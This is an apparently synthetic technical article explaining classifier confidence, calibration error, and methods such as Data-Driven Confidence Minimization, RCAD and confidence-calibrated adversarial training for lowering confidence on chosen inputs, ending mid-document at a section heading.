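# Training classifiers to be deliberately less confident on chosen inputs

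## What a classifier's confidence is and how it is judged

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they output a probability for every class along with the predicted class. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. People often use it to decide which predictions to act on and which to pass to a human expert.

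Developers can lower a classifier's confidence on some inputs (the chosen region) without changing the class it predicts. They add a term to the training loss that pulls the output in that region towards a flat or nearly flat distribution (the target distribution). If training goes well, the classifier still picks the right class in the region but has low confidence there, and it stays confident everywhere else. Whether this makes its confidence a better or worse estimate of how often it is right depends mostly on how accurate it already was in the region.

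### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network has the classes cat, dog and fox, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat" and the confidence is 0.67.

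Training usually measures how bad that output is with cross-entropy, −Σ t_k ln p_k, where t is the distribution the output should match. In ordinary training, t is a one-hot label, with 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others, so the sum is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the cat picture, that is 0.41.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.10, and the prediction for the cat picture has an entropy of 0.83. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) equates confident predictions with low-entropy outputs, and discourages them by subtracting a multiple of the entropy from the training loss. In its original form, this confidence penalty applies to every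 training example.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(t||p) = Σ t_k ln(t_k / p_k), measures how far p is from t, and is zero only when the two are identical. Cross-entropy equals H(t) + KL(t||p), so when t is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence between the flat distribution and the cat output is 0.31 in one order and 0.27 in the other, and the choice of order affects what a penalty does in training.

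### Why training keeps raising confidence

Take the cat picture again and multiply its logits by two, then by three.

| Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The predicted class is correct in every row, yet the loss falls by a factor of eight from the first row to the last. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class, and softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1 for finite logits. The derivative is therefore always negative, so each training step on that example raises the correct logit a little more, with no natural stopping point.

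Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, explain overconfidence in terms of the length and direction of the logit vector. The direction alone determines the predicted class, and once that class is correct, a longer vector means a lower loss. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the average length kept growing. It also grew on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The growth on house numbers is more troubling because nothing justifies the extra confidence on those inputs.

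Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw the side effect on test data. During part of one training run on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same data rose. The network's probabilities were getting worse even though it was picking the right class more often.

### Calibration and its error

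Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Nobody can check this for every possible confidence value with finite data, so the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares averages:

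ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Eighty fall into a high bin with average confidence 0.95, and 72 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other 20 fall into a low bin with average confidence 0.55, and 14 are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The classifier is overconfident in the high bin and underconfident in the low one, but ECE doesn't distinguish between the two because it uses the absolute value of each gap. Without bins, the measured error would be only 0.01, because overall confidence is 0.87 and overall accuracy is 0.86.

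Errors can cancel in the same way inside a bin, and this is the bigger problem for regional confidence. Suppose two groups of 50 inputs all have confidence 0.85, and the classifier is right on every input in the first group and on 35 in the second. Pooled accuracy is 0.85, so the ECE is zero, although the confidence is too low for the first group and too high for the second. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) criticises binning methods because bins drawn by score alone ignore the different subpopulations in the data. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that confidence be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall.

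### Abstaining, and spotting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence matters in practice mainly because people set thresholds on it. In selective classification, the model gives its prediction when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs from a source or class absent from the training data, often by setting a threshold on confidence as well.

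Two measures recur in this work. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

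The second measure, FPR95, has two definitions. Wei and colleagues use it as just described, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD inputs as the positives. Its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 generally differs, so FPR95 figures are not comparable across the two.

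Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can do well on them and still be very badly calibrated. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%.

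A well-calibrated classifier can also rank its inputs poorly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong one. On CIFAR-100, recalibrating the confidence after training reduced ECE in all three networks tested but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged. To narrow that gap, a method has to change the ranking. Lowering confidence in one region does this by moving the inputs there down the ranking. This helps if the classifier tends to be wrong on those inputs, but if it tends to be right, a confidence threshold will now reject correct predictions.

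### One temperature for every input

That experiment used temperature scaling for recalibration. It is the most popular method for correcting miscalibrated confidence and an obvious alternative to any training penalty. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Developers choose T after training by minimising cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. A temperature above 1 flattens the output, and one below 1 sharpens it. As T grows, confidence falls towards 1/K. Accuracy stays the same because scaling doesn't change the order of the classes.

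Temperature scaling takes little effort and works very well. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature always increases a classifier's uncertainty, under a very general definition that includes entropy. It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits guaranteed to leave every prediction unchanged.

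Temperature scaling cannot treat one region of inputs differently from the rest, because it uses the same temperature T for every input. Suppose an input in the chosen region has the logits 4, 2, 0, and a developer wants to lower its confidence from 0.87 to about 0.5. A temperature of 4 lowers it to 0.51. But the confidence of an input outside the region with the logits 6, 3, 0 then drops from 0.95 to 0.59, although the developer did not want to change it. If the two inputs had the same logits, they would have the same confidence at any temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also notes that a single global temperature cannot correct miscalibration that varies by domain or class.

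*Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) trains a second model to predict a temperature for each image, on the grounds that one value for all images is unrealistic. This can lower confidence in some regions without retraining the classifier. Unlike a training penalty, it leaves the original classifier unchanged, so anyone with the model's files can remove the adjustment.

### Accuracy against confidence in a region

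A classifier's calibration gap in a region is the absolute difference between its accuracy and its average confidence there. Lowering the average confidence shrinks the gap only while it is above the accuracy.

Suppose a region has accuracy a = 0.70 and mean confidence c = 0.90. Lowering the confidence to 0.80 halves the gap, and lowering it to 0.70 closes it. At 0.60, the classifier is underconfident by 0.10. At 0.50, the gap is 0.20, as large as it was at the start, but now the classifier is right more often than its confidence implies. A completely flat output over ten classes has a confidence of 0.10, which is calibrated only if the classifier does no better than chance in that region, so a classifier that matches a flat target while still predicting correctly is necessarily miscalibrated.

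The effect can be large. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, then lowered its confidence on willow trees only. The target probability for the correct group was about 0.19. Accuracy on willows stayed at 92%, while the ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182.

The reported ECE rise of 0.116 is larger than changes on willows alone could produce in a representative sample. Changing the output on one example can shift ECE by at most two divided by the number of examples, because it can affect both the bin the example leaves and the bin it enters. Willows are 1% of the data, so they could raise ECE by at most 0.02. Either the sample used to compute ECE had a far higher proportion of willows than the dataset, or confidence also changed on other images. An unintended change on other images is called spill-over.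 Overall accuracy, which moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point here, would not reveal it.

A classifier's confidence can start out above or below its accuracy. Guo and colleagues, and many after them, found networks overconfident. More recently, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 by raising the model's confidence instead of lowering it as usual. For a model like this, a penalty that lowers confidence on typical inputs makes calibration worse from the first step.

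Calibration also changes with the data. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, the ECE of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Hekler and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar data generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels part of the error in an underconfident model. A developer therefore has to measure a and c on labelled examples from the region itself. This takes more than a handful of examples, because with 50 examples and a true accuracy of 0.8, the estimate of a has a standard error of nearly 0.06.

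### Why anyone would lower confidence in one region

The most straightforward reason to train a classifier to be less confident on some inputs is that it is likely to get them wrong. A tumour detector trained on one hospital's slides may do badly on another's, and its confidence should fall there so that a pathologist takes over. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, train for this by pulling the output towards the uniform distribution on examples the model is likely to get wrong, and use ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. In their analysis, the penalty makes confidence a lower bound on the true probability of the most likely class. They consider this an easier goal than perfect calibration, and arguably a better one for a model that can abstain. Even training meant to reflect real doubt therefore accepts some underconfidence,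 which is justified only if it leads to better decisions about when to abstain.

A developer may also want to protect particular people from confident predictions. Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, describe someone who posts a photograph of a harmless birthmark to a public health forum, where an upload error corrupts the file. A health insurer collects the image and runs it through a freely downloadable skin classifier, which confidently labels it "melanoma", and the person loses coverage. Masking the model's output would not prevent this, because the insurer has the model's files and can remove the mask. Ashiq and colleagues instead train the model to give near-uniform outputs on the protected images and to keep its accuracy on all others. The low confidence is meant to leave the insurer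 with nothing better than a guess, not to estimate anything, so calibration on the protected images is the wrong test. The method should be judged by how close to uniform those outputs are and how much accuracy the model loses on other images.

The willow experiment is based on another case, feigned doubt. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender who wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting anyone. The lender trains its model to report low confidence for that group, then sends those applicants to a slow and demanding manual review on the pretext of caution. The model still predicts correctly whether they would repay, so it remains useful to the lender, and an auditor who checks only accuracy would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to compare accuracy with confidence on data that include people from the group.

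## Choosing the region and the examples that represent it

A training penalty acts only on examples, so a developer first has to turn the chosen region into a set of examples. The six common ways to do this are to write a rule on the input's features, name a subclass, list individual inputs, collect examples the classifier got wrong, gather unlabelled data that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and generate inputs during training. The choice depends mostly on how much the developer already knows about the region. The method also determines whether the examples have correct labels, which a penalty needs to favour the correct class.

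### Rules, subclasses and lists

A rule defines the region most exactly. If a lender defined it as self-employed applicants under 25, anyone could check whether a new application falls inside it. The lender could also collect applications from just outside, such as those from self-employed applicants aged 26, and train on them with ordinary labels so that confidence rises quickly outside the region. Rules suit data with named columns but are little use for photographs, because nobody can write a rule on pixel values that picks out willows.

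For images, the developer can use finer labels than the ones the classifier predicts, as in the willow experiment. But a classifier that predicts only broad groups isn't otherwise trained to distinguish a willow from an oak, so it has to learn the difference from the penalty. If it doesn't, its confidence changes on the other trees too.

The size of this spill-over follows from a property of cross-entropy. If a network cannot distinguish several inputs that have different targets, its best single output is the weighted average of those targets:

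best output = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each w is an input's weight in the loss and each t is its target. Suppose one tree in five is a willow, and the target probability of "tree" is 0.19 for willows and the ordinary 1 for other trees. A network that cannot distinguish willows from other trees does best by giving every tree a probability of 0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.84. It is then far more confident on willows than the developer wanted, and less confident on other trees than it should be.

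A list of instances suits a region whose members have nothing in common except that someone chose them, such as photographs of people who need protection. The network has to memorise them. A list doesn't specify how the network should treat a cropped copy of a listed photograph, or a very similar photograph of someone else, so the developer has to add examples to cover both cases.

A developer who defines the region by a rule, a subclass or a list knows it beforehand. Often, though, a developer knows only that the classifier will make mistakes on some inputs, and has to find the region from data.

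### Data-Driven Confidence Minimization

Choi and colleagues built Data-Driven Confidence Minimization (DCM) for this situation. They call the examples that represent the region the uncertainty dataset. DCM first trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then fine-tunes it on the sum of two terms:

loss = cross-entropy on labelled data + λ × cross-entropy to the uniform distribution on the uncertainty dataset

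The weight λ is 0.5 in every main experiment except one on satellite images, where it is 0.1. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), which uses the same kind of penalty, treats the second term as training on a fictitious dataset in which every input appears with every possible label. If the same photograph is labelled once as a cat, once as a dog and so on through ten classes, the best a network can do is give each class a probability of 0.1.

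The same input, or one just like it, may also be in the labelled data. The two terms then pull in opposite directions. Let q be the true label distribution of the input, p the classifier's output and K the number of classes. If the input has equal weight in both datasets, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is zero when

(p − q) + λ(p − 1/K) = 0, which gives p = (q + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

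This is again a weighted average of targets, with weight 1 on the true labels and λ on the uniform distribution. It also proves Choi and colleagues' first proposition, the lower bound on true confidence, because averaging with a uniform distribution never raises the largest probability. The proposition assumes a network flexible enough to reach the optimum at every input, and it covers only inputs in the two datasets.

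With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and a certain label, the optimal confidence on a familiar input is (1 + 0.05) / 1.5 = 0.70. An unfamiliar input appears only in the uncertainty dataset, so its optimum is 0.10. Choi and colleagues write that the ordinary loss "cancelled out" the penalty on familiar inputs, but it does so only partially, since the confidence on this familiar input should be 1. The correct class still has the highest probability whatever the value of λ, and familiar inputs still get much higher confidence than unfamiliar ones, so a threshold can separate them. Calibration is poor, however, because a classifier that is always right at a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of 0.30.

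### The classifier's own mistakes

For selective classification, DCM needs a held-out validation set with labels, from the same source as the training data. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the training data until it converges.
2. Run it on the validation set and separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones.
3. Add the correctly classified examples to the training data, and make the misclassified ones the uncertainty dataset.
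4. Fine-tune on the combined loss, drawing one batch from each set at every step.

This approach relies on future mistakes resembling past ones. Oddly, the algorithm discards the correct labels of the misclassified examples, even though the developer knows them. The most important comparison is therefore with plain fine-tuning, which trains on the validation set with its correct labels.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with one test set from the training source and a shifted one from a different source. For CIFAR-10, the shifted images have heavy blur, fog, noise or one of a dozen other corruptions. In Waterbirds, the classifier labels birds as land or water species, and the background usually indicates the answer in training but not in the shifted test set. In Camelyon17, it detects tumours in slides of lymph node tissue, and the shifted slides come from hospitals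 absent from the training data. In FMoW, it identifies land use from satellite images, and the shifted images are from later years.

The table gives AUC and ECE in percent. AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of inputs on which the classifier makes a prediction. A higher AUC and a lower ECE are better.

| Test data | AUC, fine-tuning | AUC, DCM | ECE, fine-tuning | ECE, DCM |
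|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 75.4 | 77.5 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Waterbirds | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 94.7 | 95.0 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Camelyon17, same hospitals | 99.8 | 99.5 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 84.2 | 91.6 | 23.6 | 11.5 |
| FMoW, same years | 82.8 | 82.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| FMoW, later years | 76.2 | 76.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

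DCM has a higher AUC than fine-tuning on all four shifted test sets, but the gain is large only for the new hospitals. DCM was trained without any data from those hospitals, yet its accuracy there was 78.7%, against 72.8% for fine-tuning. When required to be 90% accurate on the slides it accepts, it could accept 62.5% of all the slides, twice the share for fine-tuning. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the AUC gain is about two points, and on FMoW it is well within measurement error. An ensemble of five ordinary networks beat DCM on FMoW, with an AUC of 79.5 for later years, but it needs five times the computation.

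On data from the training source, plain fine-tuning is usually better. In the training hospitals it reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for DCM. DCM's ECE there was 9.9, and at least 5.2 points of that must also come from underconfidence, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which was 4.7%. The penalty halved the calibration error in new hospitals but made the model underconfident in the old ones, so a hospital that only analyses its own slides would do better with fine-tuning.

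The CIFAR-10 result also shows how precisely the network distinguished the images it had misclassified from the rest. If it had been unable to do so, the averaging would have pulled its confidence towards 0.70 on every image. At 95% accuracy, that would give an ECE of about 25, whereas the measured ECE was 1.0. Some of this precision may be memorisation, since the base network misclassified only about 260 of the 5,000 validation images.

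Lowering confidence on chosen examples worked better than lowering it everywhere. On FMoW images from the training years, DCM reached an AUC of 82.9, compared with 81.3 for ordinary training and 80.7 for label smoothing at a strength of 0.5, which lowers confidence everywhere.

### An unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A photograph of a house number has no correct label for a classifier of animals and vehicles, so a labelled validation set can't help find such inputs. For this case, the second DCM algorithm uses unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used, such as unannotated scans from a new hospital. This data is an unsorted mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm first trains the classifier as usual. It then fine-tunes with the same loss, using the entire mix as the uncertainty dataset and only the original training data as the labelled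 part.

Lowering confidence on familiar inputs is tolerable because the effect partly cancels out. In the CIFAR experiments, the mixture held 5,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, so five sixths of it was familiar. This reduces the effective weight of the penalty on familiar images from 0.5 to 0.42 and, with ten classes, raises the optimal confidence on them from 0.70 to 0.74. This holds only if the network treats familiar images in the mixture like those in the training data. If it memorises which images came from the mixture, the penalty on those images is not cancelled. Choi and colleagues flip and crop the images at random to discourage memorisation.

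Their second proposition states when the method separates the two groups completely. It makes four assumptions:

- Each input has only one correct label.
- Every familiar input in the mixture also appears in the training data.
- The familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with a small neighbourhood around each, do not overlap.
- The network is smooth, so its output changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance between inputs.

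If the loss is then close enough to its minimum, the classifier is more confident on every familiar input than on any unfamiliar one, and the same is true of inputs very near them.

The proof starts from the two optima, which are 0.70 and 0.10 in the ten-class case. The loss is an average over N examples, so if it is within ε of its minimum, no single example's loss can exceed its own minimum by more than Nε. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence, then puts every confidence within √(Nε/2) of its optimum. The optima are 0.60 apart, so the two groups stay separate as long as this bound is below 0.30. Smoothness extends the result to new inputs. If the gap between the groups is Δ, they remain separate within a distance of Δ/2L.

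A limit of 0.30 requires ε to be below 0.18/N, or 0.00003 for a mixture of 6,000 images, and no ordinary training run gets that close to its minimum. The second assumption also failed in practice. In the ImageNet experiment, for example, the familiar images in the mixture came from the validation set, not the training set. The proposition is best read as an explanation of why the method can work, while the reason to use it comes from the experiments.

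The results of those experiments look excellent at first. Choi and colleagues tested against four unfamiliar sources (house numbers and three collections of objects and scenes), fine-tuning separately for each. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over the four sources. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give flat outputs on a huge general collection of other images. WOODS, like DCM, uses an unlabelled mixture from the test source, but treats detection as an optimisation problem with limits on the classification error.

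| Method | Uses test-like mixture | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 73.9 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Outlier exposure | no | 75.7 | 81.1 | 59.4 |
| WOODS | yes | 72.7 | 98.0 | 12.9 |
| DCM | yes | 71.2 | 99.2 | 2.6 |

Much of DCM's lead over outlier exposure comes from its training data, which included 1,000 images from the source it later had to detect. With a different network, Choi and colleagues compared DCM with two other methods that use such a mixture. A simple classifier trained to separate the labelled data from the mixture had an AUROC of 97.9 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of three networks that uses their disagreement as a warning sign reached 99.1, the same as DCM. All the methods that used the mixture did far better than those that didn't, and they differed little from one another. Developers should expect a large gain if they can get data from the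 deployment source, but these figures don't apply otherwise.

The method reduced accuracy from 73.9% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.7% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 improved from 30.9% to 1.0%. At the theoretical optimum the correct class would always rank first, so these losses come from imperfect training, not from the objective. Applying both terms from the start of training lowered accuracy further, to about 90.5% on CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned network only to decide whether an input is familiar, and the original network to predict the class. This restores accuracy but requires running two networks.

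The method also works at a larger scale. With a transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 78.9%. FPR95 dropped from 54.1% to 2.6% for photographs of plants and animals, and from 73.0% to 35.9% for photographs of places.

DCM does much worse when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. Choi and colleagues trained a network on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 50 as unfamiliar. DCM cut accuracy from 78.3% to 71.8% and did not improve detection, with an AUROC of 74.3 against 75.4 for ordinary training. In the same test on CIFAR-10, with five classes on each side, AUROC rose from 75.7 to 81.2. With all of CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar, outlier exposure did much better than DCM, with an AUROC of 93.1 against 87.6. DCM's FPR95 was 57.5%, worse than the 45.7% of ordinary training. The likely cause is overlap between the groups,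 which violates the third assumption. Where the network cannot distinguish a familiar image from an unfamiliar one, it has to give both the same compromise output, so the familiar images lose confidence without any gain in detection.

If the developer has no separate sample from the deployment source, they can use the test inputs as the mixture. This worked slightly worse in most cases. For example, the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 against a set of small object photographs rose from 7.8% to 16.3%.

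### Inputs generated along adversarial directions

The remaining option is to generate the examples during training, which needs no extra data. Real examples are usually better when a developer can get them. In most of Choi and colleagues' comparisons, DCM, which uses real examples, beat three methods that train on synthetic outliers. But generated inputs have other uses, and the two methods below lower confidence on them for quite different reasons.

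Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, want to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their method, RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions), takes each training image x and moves it in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

x′ = x − α ∇ₓ ln p(y|x)

Here y is the correct class and α is the step size. The training loss is the cross-entropy at x minus λ times the entropy of the output at x′, so the network learns to be unsure about x′. In the original experiments, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 on most datasets. The step is about ten times as large as in adversarial training, which makes tiny changes to images and trains the network to keep predicting the original class. After RCAD's step, the image no longer looks like anything in the training data.

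Spurious features are patterns that match the training labels by chance. The reasoning is that a network relying on such a pattern has a steep gradient along it, so a large step along the gradient exaggerates the pattern. Training the network to be unsure about the resulting input then weakens its reliance on the pattern.

Setlur and colleagues prove that this works for a linear classifier with one real feature and many noisy ones, given enough data and a large enough step. The large step moves most generated points close to the decision boundary along the real feature, so lowering confidence there does little harm to what the classifier has correctly learned. With a small step, the real feature is still clearly present in the generated points, and the penalty makes the classifier unlearn it too. A simulation with 20 training examples agreed with the theory. Ordinary training stopped improving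 at about 70% test accuracy. Continuing with RCAD at a step size of α = 0.7 raised accuracy to 100%, while α = 0.01 left the classifier more dependent on noise than before.

On real images, RCAD improved test accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of six datasets and four baseline methods, but the gains were small. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.3%, whereas adversarial training lowered it to 73.2%. With only 2,000 CIFAR-100 training images, RCAD raised accuracy from 28.5% to 30.4%, which fits the idea that chance patterns matter more in small datasets. Fine-tuning a network on ImageNet gave 77.76% accuracy with RCAD and 77.45% without it. Training with RCAD takes up to 30% longer.

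Where the network lowers its confidence seems to matter more than the form of the penalty. When Setlur and colleagues replaced the entropy term with label smoothing on the same distant images, the results were similar, and perhaps better on a few datasets. Label smoothing on images only a small step away did worse than RCAD on every dataset.

RCAD also helped against simple attacks. When an attacker made small changes to CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was 74.5% with RCAD and 67.4% with ordinary training. This is an unusual case in which the developer wants an effect outside the region, because nobody needs predictions for the generated images. The classification tests measured accuracy but not calibration.

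### A target that flattens with distance

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses generated inputs to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct class with high confidence on such inputs, as long as no pixel has changed by more than ε. An attacker who goes slightly beyond ε, or who changes the image in another way, often still succeeds. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this happens because a network cannot sensibly extend high confidence to arbitrary inputs, while low confidence is easier to extend.

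Their method, CCAT, does the following in each training step:

1. Leave half the batch unchanged and train on it with ordinary labels.
2. For each image in the other half, search within ε for the change that gives some wrong class the highest possible confidence.
3. Measure d, the largest change to any pixel, and set g = (1 − d/ε)^ρ, with ρ = 10.
4. Train on the changed image with the target g × one-hot label + (1 − g) × uniform distribution.

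The target is the ordinary label at d = 0 and uniform across the classes at d = ε. The exponent makes it flatten quickly. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 0.41 at d = ε/10, 0.20 at ε/5 and 0.10 at ε/2. In use, the classifier rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold, so an attack has to produce a wrong prediction with confidence above that threshold.

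A flat target also avoids a conflict in standard adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues consider two inputs from different classes that are exactly ε apart. Adversarial training assigns both classes to the same point with full confidence, so the best a network can do is predict the more common class and get the other wrong. In CCAT, the generated example at that point has a flat target, while the real input keeps its ordinary label. The average of the two targets is therefore highest for the correct class, and the error is zero. This is the same arithmetic as the partial cancellation in DCM.

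To test the method, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the unchanged images the network classifies correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, with many restarts, and kept the worst result for each image. The table gives the percentage error among accepted inputs for house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. Their method and adversarial training both used only the first kind of attack during training. The adversarial training here also left half of its training images unchanged, and it too could reject inputs.

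| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel (seen in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Twice that change | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limited total change (L₂) | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limited total change (L₁) | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Large change to a few pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

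CCAT does much better than adversarial training against most attacks not used in training, and random noise optimised to produce high confidence never passed its threshold. It also loses less accuracy. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, with no rejection, its error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. But on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack both had trained on, and nearly useless when that attack could change images twice as much. TRADES, another defence, had an error of only 43.5% against the trained attack, though with a much larger network.

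CCAT's reported error rates may also be too low, because they depend heavily on how hard the evaluator searches for attacks. On SVHN, the best single attack run against CCAT achieved an error of 23.6%, while all runs combined reached 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take CCAT's larger gap as evidence that it is harder to break. The gap also means an attacker with more patience or a better method could plausibly push the error above 39.1%.

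Distance in pixel values is a crude guide to how unsure a classifier should be. A person can usually still recognise an image after a change of size ε, so the flat target there is a precaution against attacks, not an estimate of how ambiguous the image is. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) generate ambiguous images by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to blend the characteristics of different classes. They label each image with a graded confidence, then correct the labels because the proportions of the blend do not exactly match the right confidence.

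## Choosing the output the classifier should give there

Once the developer has examples from the chosen region, they have to decide what the classifier should output on them. DCM uses the uniform distribution as the target. A classifier that matches this target exactly gives every class the same probability, so it has no preferred class. A developer who wants low confidence and correct predictions needs a target that slightly favours the correct class.

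### The label-biased target

Rabanser and colleagues use such a target. They choose a number e between 0 and 1, give that much probability to the correct class, and divide the rest equally among all classes, including the correct one:

- correct class: e + (1 − e)/K
- each other class: (1 − e)/K

The correct class therefore gets exactly e more probability than any other class, however many classes there are. Setting e = 0 gives the uniform distribution, and e = 1 gives the ordinary one-hot label. The table shows the target for e = 0.15.

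| Number of classes | Correct class | Each other class | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.283 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.1925 | 0.0425 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.1585 | 0.0085 | 2.93 |

The last column is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is how much larger the correct class's logit has to be than the others. With few classes, the same e leaves a much smaller margin, so a small error in the logits is more likely to change the prediction.

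This is the same formula as label smoothing with a strength of 1 − e. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, call 0.1 the standard strength. With 20 classes, that strength gives the correct class a target of 0.905, while e = 0.15 gives a strength of 0.85 and a target of 0.1925. Stutz and colleagues use a target of the same form for adversarial images, with g in place of e.

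### One loss inside the region and another outside

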